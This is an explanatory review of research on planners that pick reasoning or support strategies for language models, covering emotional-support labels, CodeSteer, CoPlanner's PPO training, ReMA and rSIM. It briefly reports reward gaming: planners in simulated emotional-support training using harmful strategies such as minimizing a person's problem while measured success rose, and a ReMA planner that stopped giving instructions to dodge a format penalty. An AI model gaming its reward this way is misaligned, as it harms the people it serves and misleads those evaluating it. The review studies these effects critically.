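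Compared with the simpler reward, the reward for confidence changed macro F1 by between −0.1 and +3.0 points. It also lowered Qwen's bias on ESConv from 1.73 to 1.12 and LLaMA's from 1.27 to 1.03, but barely changed bias on ExTES.

Training on simulated conversations can also narrow a planner's choices. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, tested four planners, each with three language models. In emotional support, the two planners that relied mainly on reinforcement learning with simulated users were more biased than simple prompting. With GPT-4.1, their bias was 1.61 and 1.80, compared with 1.38 for prompting. The two that searched through possible continuations during the conversation were less biased than prompting, at 1.20 and 1.32.

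The mix of strategies changed most when Huang and colleagues used a different model to play the user, so the planners may have learned what worked on one simulated user. When the researchers added harmful strategies to the list, such as minimizing the person's problem, two planners used them more often as training went on, and the planners' measured success often rose too. Chain-of-Strategy Optimization also relies on a simulated user and a model as judge, so high grades in its simulations are weak evidence that the chosen strategies would help a real person.

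### What agreement with the labels measures

Each label in ESConv records the strategy one helper used, which was not necessarily the best one. Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) argue in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* that there is often no single correct strategy for continuing such a conversation. If two strategies are equally good, a model that picks the unlabelled one is marked wrong. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target, and none of these experiments measured how often a second human helper would choose the same strategy as the first.

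Kang and colleagues tested whether the labels matter to the quality of the replies. They had models write replies with different strategies, and people rated how satisfied the person seeking help would be, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source of the strategy | ChatGPT | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94 | 3.80 |
| Random choice | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| The model's own choice | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| The human helper's label | 4.06 | 4.02 |

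Using the labelled strategy instead of a random one raised the average score by only about 0.15 points. The effect on bad replies was larger. Raters scored 16.7% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies below 3, compared with 8.0% when the trained planner chose the strategy and 3.8% when it used the labelled strategy. The labels seem to be a rough guide to good choices and most useful for avoiding poor ones, though these figures come from only 100 conversations.

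The labels in ExTES are a weaker standard because they come from ChatGPT's own conversations. Zhao and colleagues appear to have used ExTES labels in their test as well, and another OpenAI model judged their training pairs. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore reflect tendencies that the two OpenAI models share.

Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Before training, LLaMA 3.1 8B had a macro F1 of 29.8 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues and 6.8 in the one by Zhou and colleagues, although both used ExTES. Zhou and colleagues used twice as many strategies and a different prompt.

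A well-chosen strategy can still produce a poor reply if the model does not carry it out. Madani and colleagues found that LLaMA 3 8B followed a named support strategy in 59% of its replies and gave more generic replies in longer conversations. Moving most of the conversation into the opening instructions raised this rate to as much as 82% without training. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of each strategy raised it to 94%. The researchers measured these rates with a classifier they had trained on similar examples, which may favour the fine-tuned model.

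### Writing a program or reasoning in words

In the second case, a computer can check the answers. A short program can easily solve many puzzles and calculations that a model working in words is prone to get wrong, while the reverse is often true of questions that depend on common sense. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) tested how well six models choose between writing code and reasoning in words.

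In two of the tasks, the models always used code or text when the prompt told them which to use. When the prompt left the choice to them, they often chose badly. GPT-4o could run the programs it wrote using OpenAI's Code Interpreter. It multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code, and got both right. For numbers in between, it often used text and made mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 switched to code earlier and got every multiplication right.

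The same thing happened in Game 24, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals 24. The two weaker models mostly used code and solved more of the puzzles than GPT-4o, which never used it.

Chen and colleagues did not include a random-choice baseline, but they tested prompts that always required text and prompts that always required code. The average of the two scores is what a coin flip between them would achieve. The table compares this average with two ways of letting the model choose. In the first, the prompt contains only the question. In the second, the model rates its confidence in each approach and uses the one it rated higher.

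| Model | Question only | Coin flip (calculated) | Model rates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 80.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| o1-preview | 88.2 | 87.6 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.5 | 73.4 | 69.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.4 | 68.6 | 49.0 |

To calculate these figures, Chen and colleagues divided each score on a task by the best score any method achieved on that task with the same model, then averaged the results over 14 tasks (five for o1-preview). The figures are therefore not percentages of problems solved.

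With only the question in the prompt, no model scored more than 0.6 points above chance, and GPT-4o-mini scored 9 points below it. Asking for ratings helped GPT-4o but made most of the other models do worse than chance. This is close to the CoPlanner result, with a wider range of models and two options instead of ten.

Unlike in many of the logic puzzles, a good choice of strategy could clearly improve accuracy. GPT-4o got 100% of the multiplications right with code and 38% in words, but 64% of the date questions right with code and 88% in words. Using the better approach on each of the 14 tasks would have solved 74.4% of the problems on average, compared with 66.0% for choosing between them by coin flip. Each task had more than 300 trials, so luck explains little of this difference.

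But "use code" covers programs of very different quality. When the prompt required code in Game 24, GPT-4o solved only 5% of the puzzles. Models often wrote a program that checked one guess instead of searching through all the combinations.

### How CodeSteer learns to guide a solver

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *CodeSteer* by training a small planner, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, to guide a larger solver, GPT-4o. In the first round, the planner prompts the solver to use code or text. It then either accepts the answer or writes new guidance, such as a request for a more thorough search. The system returns the last answer after at most five rounds.

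Two checkers assist the planner. The symbolic checker is a fixed script that looks for loops, searches and similar features in the solver's program, to detect code that merely restates a guess. The self-answer checker has GPT-4o write and run a separate program to test the current answer.

For supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o play both planner and solver, with extra hints, and kept 12,000 records that ended in a correct answer. In one record, the planner may suggest code and finish, while in another it may first suggest text, which fails, and then code. Because both records end correctly, imitating them does not teach the planner to prefer starting with code. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of the last two rounds in each record.

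They then used DPO on 5,500 pairs of alternative suggestions for the same point in a session. A session that ends in round *i* scores 15 − *i* if the answer is correct and −*i* if it is wrong. An earlier suggestion receives the average score of its continuations. Suppose the planner first suggests code, and two continuations end in round 2, one with a correct answer and the other with a wrong one. Their scores are 13 and −2, so the suggestion scores 5.5. If the planner first suggests text instead and both continuations end in round 2 with wrong answers, that suggestion scores −2. The two suggestions' scores differ by more than 2 and one is positive, so they form a training pair, with code preferred.

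This method uses a preference-training loss, but its training signal is whether the answer is correct, as in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The result shows that a DPO loss can teach a planner to give better guidance when the preference pairs favour such guidance, but it remains unclear whether human labellers would produce such pairs.

The test had 37 tasks that were hard for GPT-4o, with 100 problems each. The planner had trained on other problems from 28 of these tasks, and the remaining nine were new to it. The scores in the table are relative to the best method on each task, as in the 2024 experiments.

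| Method | 28 familiar tasks | 9 new tasks | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 59.3 | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| Always text | 56.7 | 37.9 | 52.1 |
| Always code | 71.6 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| Coin flip (calculated) | 64.2 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| One choice by a supervised planner | 79.7 | 72.1 | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |

CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's score from 53.3 to 86.4, and the gain was even larger on the new tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which worked without code, scored 82.7. Like the 2024 study, this one had no random-choice baseline, but GPT-4o on its own scored below the calculated result of choosing by coin flip.

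The second-to-last row comes closest to testing selection alone. Here Chen and colleagues trained the same small model, using only supervised fine-tuning, to choose once between text and code. It beat the coin flip by 17 points and always using code by 8, and it still beat both on the new tasks. Supervised training therefore seems to have taught it something general about when code is better.

However, part of CodeSteer's lead must have another source. In Game 24, always using text solved 23% of the puzzles and always using code solved 11%, so choosing perfectly between those attempts could solve at most 34%. The supervised planner reached 43% and CodeSteer 93%. A general-purpose prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, reached 88% without training. Getting GPT-4o to write the right kind of program mattered most in this game, and that depends on the hint rather than on the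 choice between code and text.

### What each part of CodeSteer contributes

Chen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed:

| Version | Familiar tasks | New tasks | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Without DPO | 80.0 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Without DPO or the doubled weights | 79.7 | 70.9 | 77.6 |
| Without the symbolic checker | 80.1 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
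| Without the self-answer checker | 78.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o as prompted planner, with both checkers | 77.0 | 67.9 | 74.8 |

DPO added 7.3 points to the score from supervised fine-tuning, including 5.1 points on the new tasks. The checkers made a larger difference. Removing the symbolic checker lowered the score by 9.1 points, and removing the self-answer checker lowered it by 11.4. On the new tasks, the drops were 12.7 and 17.1 points. These contributions do not add up to the total gain because the parts work together, and a planner that has learned to rely on a checker may do especially badly without it.

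The self-answer checker helps with the choice of strategy, but it also gives the system another way to detect mistakes, because it has GPT-4o write a program even when the planner has suggested answering in text. Together with the extra rounds, the checker gives CodeSteer several attempts at a problem that GPT-4o alone tries only once.

It is harder to tell how much supervised fine-tuning contributed, because Chen and colleagues do not report a score for the untrained Llama model as planner. The nearest comparison is GPT-4o as a prompted planner, which scored 74.8 with extra hints and both checkers. The much smaller Llama planner scored 79.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

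The trained planner also helped solvers it had not worked with in training. On five tasks, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 29.1 to 92.0, Mistral Large's from 31.0 to 59.8 and GPT-3.5's from 8.6 to 42.3. Chen and colleagues had picked tasks on which CodeSteer clearly affected GPT-4o's results, so these gains are probably larger than they would be across all 37 tasks. On a puzzle about placing eight queens on a chessboard, the guidance raised Claude's score from 4% to 87% but lowered Mistral Large's from 60% to 41%.

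## Training a planner by reinforcement learning with a fixed solver

CodeSteer's planner learned from recorded pairs of suggestions, whereas CoPlanner's planner learned by trial and error with a live solver, which itself never changed.

Wang and colleagues set this up as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- **State:** the problem and everything the solver has written so far.
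- **Action:** the choice of a strategy, which a language model then turns into a hint.
- **Transition:** the solver follows the hint, and its reply becomes part of the next state.
- **Reward:** 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing for the steps in between.

The solver always outputs its most probable next token, so its reply depends only on the problem, the earlier steps and the hint. This removes one source of randomness from the reward.

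Training updates two networks, a policy network and a value network. Each has a single transformer layer with a width of 64, which is tiny compared with a language model. Both work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A separate, frozen version of Mistral, adapted to produce embeddings, creates one for the state and one for each strategy's instruction. The policy network scores how well each strategy matches the state and turns the scores into ten probabilities. The planner samples a strategy from these probabilities during training and takes the most probable one during testing. The value network estimates the reward to expect from the current state.

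### One update with numbers

The networks learn through PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Suppose the policy network gives contradiction a probability of 20% in the first round, and the planner picks it. The planner then picks reflection in the second round, and the solver answers correctly. The value network had predicted a reward of 0.1 at the start and 0.4 after the first round.

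PPO first calculates the advantage *A* of each choice, which measures how much better things went than the value network expected:

δₜ = *R*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

*A*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + …

*R*ₜ is the reward right after choice *t*, and *V*(*s*ₜ) is the value network's estimate for the state in which the planner made that choice. The discount rate γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The parameter λ = 0.95 controls how much credit for later surprises goes back to earlier choices.

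The second choice ends the session, so its advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.60. For the first choice, δ is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.296, and the advantage is 0.296 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.86. Both are positive, so training should make both choices more probable. PPO limits how far one update can go by maximising the average of this quantity over many choices:

PPO objective = min(*r*ₜ(θ)*A*ₜ, clip(*r*ₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ₜ), where *r*ₜ(θ) = *p*_θ(*c*ₜ | *s*ₜ)/*p*_old(*c*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

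Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *p*_θ(*c*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the network now gives to the chosen strategy *c*ₜ, and *p*_old is the probability it gave before the update. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end. CoPlanner uses ε = 0.1.

The table shows the objective for choosing contradiction at several new probabilities. If the answer had been wrong, the same calculation would have given an advantage of −1.02.

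| New probability | Ratio | Objective, answer right | Objective, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| 18% | 0.9 | 0.77 | −0.92 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.86 | −1.02 |
| 22% | 1.1 | 0.95 | −1.12 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.95 | −1.53 |

After a right answer, the objective stops growing once the choice's probability reaches 22%, so one success doesn't push the probability any higher. After a wrong answer, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 18%. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if the probability of a bad choice has risen to 30%, the full penalty still applies and pushes it back down.

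Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO scored 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and −0.39 without any limit.

The limit applies to each update separately and is measured from the probabilities the previous update produced. The probability of a strategy that keeps succeeding can therefore rise from 20% to 22%, then to about 24%, and so on. The objective has no term like the KL penalty in RLHF, which would keep the policy near its starting point.

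### Imitation and the difficulty filter

Wang and colleagues gave the policy network some initial training before reinforcement learning, because an untrained planner would waste many sessions on poor choices. They ran 32 sessions on each training problem with randomly chosen strategies and kept those that ended in a correct answer, which gave them 88,441 examples for LogiQA and 17,200 for BBH. They then trained the network to predict which strategy was used at each point.

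Imitating random choices can teach a planner to select strategies because only the records that led to correct answers are kept. If contradiction leads to a correct answer in 60% of the sessions on some kind of problem and enumeration in 30%, contradiction appears twice as often in the remaining records. A network that learns these proportions gives contradiction twice the probability of enumeration, and a planner that always takes the most probable strategy will choose contradiction every time. PPO can then help where the proportions are hard to learn or where a first strategy works only if the right second one follows.

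The network predicted the recorded strategy in 77.6% of held-out examples for LogiQA and 60.5% for BBH. Both figures are suspiciously high, though Wang and colleagues treat the higher one as a sign of a better starting point. The recorded choices were random, so a network can predict them only to the extent that the alternatives fail. If 39% of random sessions succeed, as in the LogiQA test with Mistral, even a perfect predictor would match the record at most 1/(10 × 0.39), or about 26%, of the time. Easily predicted "finish" steps at the end of each session could explain part of the excess. The recorded state may also have included the solver's reply to the hint, since its formal definition lists the current round's reply. That reply would often reveal the strategy, so the network would have partly learned to recognise strategies that the solver had already used.

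The second aid is a filter based on the same 32 sessions. PPO training used only problems solved in 5% to 90% of these random-choice sessions, or 2 to 28 of the 32. If the solver always succeeds or always fails on a problem, the value network soon predicts the reward correctly, so every advantage is close to zero and the planner learns nothing.

Later theory supports this reasoning. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bae, Hong and colleagues showed that when a model trains on its own answers, the learning signal has a minimum proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. This product is 0.25 for a problem solved half the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.05 at 5%. Their experiments give less support to a filter like CoPlanner's, which measures difficulty once, before PPO begins. When they filtered problems once by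 the starting model's success rate, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics tests, the same as without a filter. Rechecking difficulty throughout training added about 4 points.

Imitation used all the training problems, but PPO on LogiQA used only 100 of those that passed the filter. The main run lasted 5,000 steps and took about four hours on one GPU. If a step is one choice of strategy, as is usual, the run had roughly 25 sessions per LogiQA problem.

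### The trained scores

The table compares the trained planner with random choice. The last column gives each gap in standard errors, first by the cautious method and then by the rule of thumb used earlier for the untrained planners.

| Model and test | Random choice | Trained planner | Gap in questions | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, LogiQA | 39.4 | 44.3 | 10 of 203 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
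| LLaMA, LogiQA | 42.9 | 54.2 | 23 of 203 | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| Mistral, BBH | 38.8 | 40.7 | about 61 of 3,200 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| LLaMA, BBH | 48.6 | 50.1 | about 48 of 3,200 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The trained planner has a modest lead over random choice. It did better in all four cases, but only LLaMA's gap on LogiQA is clearly larger than sampling error. Over both models, the trained planner answered 200 of the 406 LogiQA questions correctly, compared with 167 each for random and prompted choice. It also beat prompted choice in all four cases, by 3.8 to 8.9 points, and both BBH gaps are at least three standard errors.

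In the paper's summary, Wang and colleagues report that CoPlanner with LLaMA beat the previous best method by a relative 9.94% on LogiQA and 3.09% on BBH. On LogiQA, it scored 54.2%, against 49.3% for the previous best method, which was LLaMA answering directly with no planner. The difference of 4.9 points is about ten questions, or 1.0 to 1.4 standard errors. On BBH, the previous best method was random choice, and CoPlanner beat it by 1.5 points.

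### Which parts of the training mattered

Wang and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time, using Mistral. They report each result as a relative drop in score, and the table gives the corresponding scores.

| Version | LogiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training | 44.3 | 40.7 |
| Without the filter | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| Without PPO (imitation only) | 41.4 | 40.2 |
| Without imitation (PPO only) | 40.1 | 40.4 |
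| Random choice | 39.4 | 38.8 |

They conclude that the filter helps PPO a lot, and note that PPO without it does worse than imitation alone. The differences are in a plausible direction but tiny. On LogiQA, imitation alone answered two more questions correctly than PPO without the filter. Even by the rule of thumb, none of the six drops from the complete version exceeds about 1.2 standard errors.

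The row without PPO is the most relevant to the claim about reinforcement learning. PPO added 2.9 points to imitation on LogiQA (six questions) and 0.5 points on BBH (about 16 questions out of 3,200). On BBH, the complete version beat random choice by 1.9 points, and imitation alone accounted for 1.4 of them. These results give little evidence that PPO was necessary. They better support the broader idea of learning from interaction, because the imitation stage also tried strategies on the solver and kept those that led to correct answers. There are no such comparisons for LLaMA, which had the largest gain.

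Performance peaked at two rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer exchanges confuse the solver with redundant steps and make the policy harder to learn. With ten strategies, there are 100 possible two-round plans and 1,000 three-round plans, and the planner still receives only one reward per session, however many choices it makes.

Longer training did not reliably help either. The researchers trained for between 2,500 and 40,000 steps, and performance declined after 5,000. Beyond 20,000 steps, it began to recover on LogiQA. They think PPO first learns easy improvements on the imitated policy, then drifts too far from it, and may find more complex patterns if training continues. PPO training used only 100 LogiQA problems, so the planner may also have adapted to those problems, although that would not explain the recovery. Some of the rise and fall could be noise, since one LogiQA question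 changes the score by half a point.

The main results use two rounds and 5,000 steps, the best settings in these comparisons. If the comparisons used the test questions, the scores after training are somewhat too high.

### A better choice or a better habit

A planner can beat random choice without matching strategies to problems, as in the earlier example with 100 puzzles. If it always picks the strategy that works most often, it has learned which one is best overall, but not which one suits each puzzle.

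Researchers who study the choice between algorithms have long separated these two achievements. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey of the field, distinguishes choosing one algorithm for a whole set of problems from choosing one for each problem. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) scores selectors on a scale between the algorithm that did best on the training problems and a perfect choice for each problem. For accuracy, this amounts to

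share of the gap closed = (selector − best fixed strategy)/(oracle selection − best fixed strategy)

In the example, always picking elimination solves 80 puzzles and the oracle solves all 100, so a planner that solves 85 closes a quarter of the gap.

Wang and colleagues do not report results for the best fixed strategy or the oracle, so readers cannot calculate this share for CoPlanner. They also do not report how often the trained planner picked each strategy. By contrast, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* compares its learned selectors with each fixed method and with random choice.

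The missing comparison matters because the tenth entry in the list is "finish". If the planner picks it in the first round, the solver answers with no hint, much as in direct prompting. For LLaMA on LogiQA, direct prompting scored 49.3% and random choice 42.9%. A planner that learned only to stop immediately could therefore have gained about 6.4 of the 11.3 points in CoPlanner's largest improvement without choosing a strategy.

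On BBH, the opposite habit, not stopping early, would have helped LLaMA. If random choice picks "finish" first in one session out of ten, and those sessions score the same as direct prompting (44.0%), the other sessions must average about 49.1%. Learning not to stop early would then account for about 0.5 of the 1.5 points gained.

In another experiment, a planner did settle on such a habit. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a planner that could tell a solver to break a problem into parts, rewrite it more simply, or just solve it. The solver was trained as well. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon gave no instruction on any problem, which avoided the penalty for badly formatted output. A planner with 8 billion parameters, trained with the same kind of reward, varied its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

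CoPlanner's training did little to discourage the planner from habitually favoring the same strategies. Its objective includes a bonus for spreading probability over several strategies, with a weight of 0.00001. A perfectly even spread over ten strategies would add only 0.00002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Oota and colleagues' shuffling test would show whether the trained planner's picks fit the problems, and it needs no further training.

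### Whether training closed the gap or bypassed it

Wang and colleagues see their result as a remedy for the weakness at planning they find in language models. This is a reasonable description of the whole system, since CoPlanner gives its users more correct answers and it makes no practical difference to them which component chose the strategy.

However, the experiment does not show what training teaches a language model, because it changed no language model's weights. If someone asked LLaMA after the experiment which strategy suits a problem, it would answer exactly as before. The training bypassed the gap by adding a component. To compare reinforcement learning with RLHF, researchers would have to train the same language model both ways and then test how it chooses strategies.

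What the small networks learned also depends on the other components, because the reward reflects which request led this solver to a correct answer after this language model turned it into a hint. In the puzzle about counterfeit goods, enumeration failed because the hint was poor. A planner trained on many such failures will learn to avoid enumeration, even on problems where a more careful solver would do well with it.

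If the planner's choices really do fit the problems, most of the relevant information must already be in the embeddings, because a network with one small layer cannot do much reasoning of its own. That would mean a frozen language model can represent what kind of problem it has been given. The model might then choose poorly when prompted for a strategy because it does not use this information. But the embeddings come from a separate version of Mistral, so they reveal little about what LLaMA represents. The planner also would have needed little information about the problems if it mostly learned a habit.

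A planner can also be trained without reinforcement learning. *Plan before Solving* (2025) describes running four strategies on each of about 13,000 problems, scoring every attempt for correctness, quality of reasoning and efficiency, and training a small language model to predict the scores. This method needs no trial and error during training, but the number of attempts would grow quickly if the planner had to choose several strategies in a row.

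Tests with new solvers and new tasks would help distinguish the readings. If a planner trained with Mistral also improved LLaMA's answers, it would have learned something about the problems, not just Mistral's weaknesses. If a planner trained on LogiQA helped on BBH, what it learned would apply to more than one style of question. Such tests still need the best fixed strategy as a baseline, because a planner that always picks the same useful strategy could also pass them. CoPlanner's evaluation includes neither test. CodeSteer passed similar ones, and *rSIM* (2025) and *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) also report planners that work with a new solver.

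*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses CoPlanner's basic arrangement with a more capable planner. A small language model writes advice in its own words instead of choosing from a list of strategies, and reinforcement learning changes that model's weights while the solver stays fixed. On a test about calculating taxes, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. Bad advice can therefore lower a solver's score, as it may have done in CoPlanner, and training the advisor can make its advice useful without changing the solver, though this test had only 25 problems.

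The trained advisor's advice was often more specific than a strategy. For one software bug, the advisor wrote a general four-part plan with a guess at the solution before training, and a single command to search the code for the word "statistics" afterward. The trained advisor did not significantly change GPT-4o mini's performance on the mathematics test MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues explain that an advisor helps only if it can learn something the solver has not already learned. Much of the gain on other tasks may therefore come from knowledge of the task, such as how to translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources.

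On Kalamang translation, the advisor helped GPT-4o mini, the solver it was trained with, much more than it helped GPT-5. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 33.1 to 45.8 on a scale that measures similarity to a correct translation. GPT-5's score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8, partly because GPT-5 already translated better without advice.

Asawa and colleagues also compared training an advisor with training the solver itself. Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.2 on Kalamang without any training, 39.0 with a trained advisor and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own weights, so keeping the solver fixed and training an advisor gave a score 3.4 points lower than training the solver. *EPO* (2025) reports the reverse for online shopping tasks, where a frozen GPT-4o guided by a trained strategy model did better than an earlier agent trained directly by reinforcement learning. It attributes this to separating the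 strategy model from the solver, which it says prevents the agent's behaviour from overfitting, but the two systems used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

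## Training planner and solver together

A planner that trains with a fixed solver can only learn what already works with that solver. If both learn, the solver can also get better at using the planner's suggestions, but it is harder to tell which one improved.

*rSIM*, by Sijia Chen, Baochun Li and Di Niu, treats the planner as a leader and the solver as a follower. The planner picks one of nine strategies before each solution step: self-reflection, decomposition, deliberative thinking, validation, summarization, prioritization, sub-planning, continuation or termination. Most of these are ways to manage a solution. None are kinds of reasoning like contradiction or analogy, which make up half of CoPlanner's list.

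The planner is a small language model with an added output layer that gives each strategy a score. A session runs as follows:

1. The planner reads the problem and the steps so far, and picks a strategy.
2. The system inserts a fixed sentence for that strategy into the solver's text, such as "Please analyze this problem step by step".
3. The solver writes until it produces a blank line, which marks the end of a step.
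4. The planner reads the new step and picks again, until it picks termination.

The inserted sentence is the same for every problem, so a trained rSIM planner, unlike CoPlanner, provides no problem-specific hints. It can help only by picking a good strategy or stopping at the right time.

The researchers first had to teach the solver to separate its steps with blank lines. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 of its own solutions, using only ones with wrong answers so that it would learn the layout but no mathematics.

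### The two rewards

The planner and the solver have different rewards, which share one part:

Planner's reward = accuracy + termination − repetition

Solver's reward = accuracy + format + obedience

Accuracy depends on the final answer. Termination is 1 if the planner's last choice was to terminate and −1 otherwise. Repetition is the share of the planner's choices in that session that went to its most frequent strategy. Format depends on whether the answer has the required form. Obedience is the share of steps in which the solver followed the chosen strategy.

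Suppose the planner picks decomposition, self-reflection, self-reflection, validation and termination. The solver follows four of the five choices and gets the right answer. If accuracy and format are worth 1 each, the planner receives 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the solver receives 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8.

The repetition penalty is far stronger than CoPlanner's bonus for variety, which could add only 0.00002. But the penalty encourages variety within a session whether or not the strategies suit the problem, so a planner that went through all nine strategies in the same order on every problem would lose only 0.11. The penalty also favours longer sessions, because a planner that terminates immediately has used only one strategy and loses a full point.

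### The group-relative advantage

Instead of a value network like CoPlanner's, rSIM uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. The planner and solver attempt each problem 16 times, and the advantage of each attempt is

*A* = (reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, suppose the planner's rewards for a group of four attempts are 1.6 and 1.5 for two right answers, and 0.6 and 0.5 for two wrong ones. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the advantages are 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Every choice in an attempt gets the same advantage, including a poor choice in an attempt that reached the right answer.

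Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If all four attempts are right and the rewards are 1.6, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5, the standard deviation is only 0.05, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A small difference in repetition then counts about as much as the difference between right and wrong did before. On problems that the pair always or never solves, the planner can therefore learn only to vary its strategies and to terminate properly.

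Training maximises a weighted sum of the planner's and solver's objectives, with weight λ on the planner's and 1 − λ on the solver's. In the first stage λ is 0.7, which emphasises the planner, and in the second it is 0.3. The researchers used two stages because equal weights often led to conflicting updates, and because it was unclear whether the planner or the solver had caused a success or failure. Their pseudocode, however, seems to switch the weights in the opposite order. The weights may also matter less than they appear to, because the planner and solver are separate networks. λ therefore only scales the signal that updates each network, and the researchers' optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a constant scaling.

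### Prompted planners of different sizes

The researchers also tested planners that they prompted to choose strategies but did not train for the task. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems solved with Llama models. The trained planners learned on MATH with a smaller solver, and the researchers did not train the 70B solver.

| Planner | 1B solver | 3B solver | 70B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
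| None | 30.6 | 48.0 | 77.0 |
| Prompted, 3B | 27.4 | 46.4 | 79.1 |
| Prompted, 70B | 33.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| Trained, 1B | not tested | not tested | 83.2 |
| Trained, 3B | not tested | not tested | 86.3 |

With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each difference in score is at most about one point. The prompted 3B planner lowered the 1B solver's score by 3.2 points and the prompted 70B planner raised it by 2.7, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. The prompted 70B planner raised the 70B solver's score by 7 points.

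Qwen2.5 models show the same pattern. A prompted 7B planner added 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the solver, and a prompted 14B planner added 4.4 to 7.0.

Neither version of the paper includes a planner that chooses at random, even in the appendices, so the gains over a solver working alone may come partly from the added text and steps. With a 7B solver, a prompted 14B planner raised the average number of tokens per problem from 247 to 935. The solver could have used those tokens for several attempts and a majority vote.

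Comparing the two prompted Llama planners avoids much of this problem, because both add steps and use the same strategies. The 70B planner beat the 3B planner by 5.9, 9.1 and 4.9 points with the three solvers, so its choices were probably better. It may have matched strategies to problems, favored better strategies regardless of the problem, or stopped at better times. It may also have revealed part of the solution in its instructions. But if it had done this often, the 1B solver should have gained far more than 2.7 points, because the 70B model solves 77% of the problems by itself.

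These results narrow Wang and colleagues' claim that prompting does not enable a model to pick the right strategy. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the small prompted planners here also helped little or did harm. The larger ones helped every solver without being trained for the task. Prompting therefore seems to fail with small models rather than in general, although only a comparison with random choice could confirm that the large planners select strategies. The 70B Llama planner also comes from a later release than the smaller one, so the two differ in more than size.

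### What the trained planners learned

The trained 1B planner did about as well as the prompted planner 70 times its size, and the trained 3B planner did 2.3 points better. Both were paired with a solver they had not trained with.

The planners were trained only on MATH, and their transfer to other subjects was mixed. On TheoremQA, a set of 800 questions that require applying theorems, the 70B solver scored 32.3% alone, 39.0% with the 1B planner and 41.8% with the 3B planner. On FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about company finances, the 1B planner added only two correct answers and the 3B planner only four, which could easily be chance.

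The researchers gave their Qwen planners further training on 18,000 coding exercises. This raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, by 17 to 24 points and changed results on mathematics by less than 2 points. A planner can therefore learn a new kind of task without forgetting an old one. But the size of the gain suggests that planners must learn much of what works for programming separately from what works for mathematics.

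Another experiment tested how much the choice of strategy matters by removing one strategy at a time from a trained planner's options, so that the planner had to use its second choice. With a 7B planner and a 0.5B solver, the MATH score fell from 45.2% to 36.9% without self-reflection and to 42.8% without decomposition, but only to 44.8% without sub-planning. The solver's success depended on which strategy it received.

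However, in a separate count, a planner chose self-reflection most often on all four problem sets examined, despite the repetition penalty. The planner may favor self-reflection in general rather than choose it carefully for each problem, and the paper has no shuffling test to distinguish the two.

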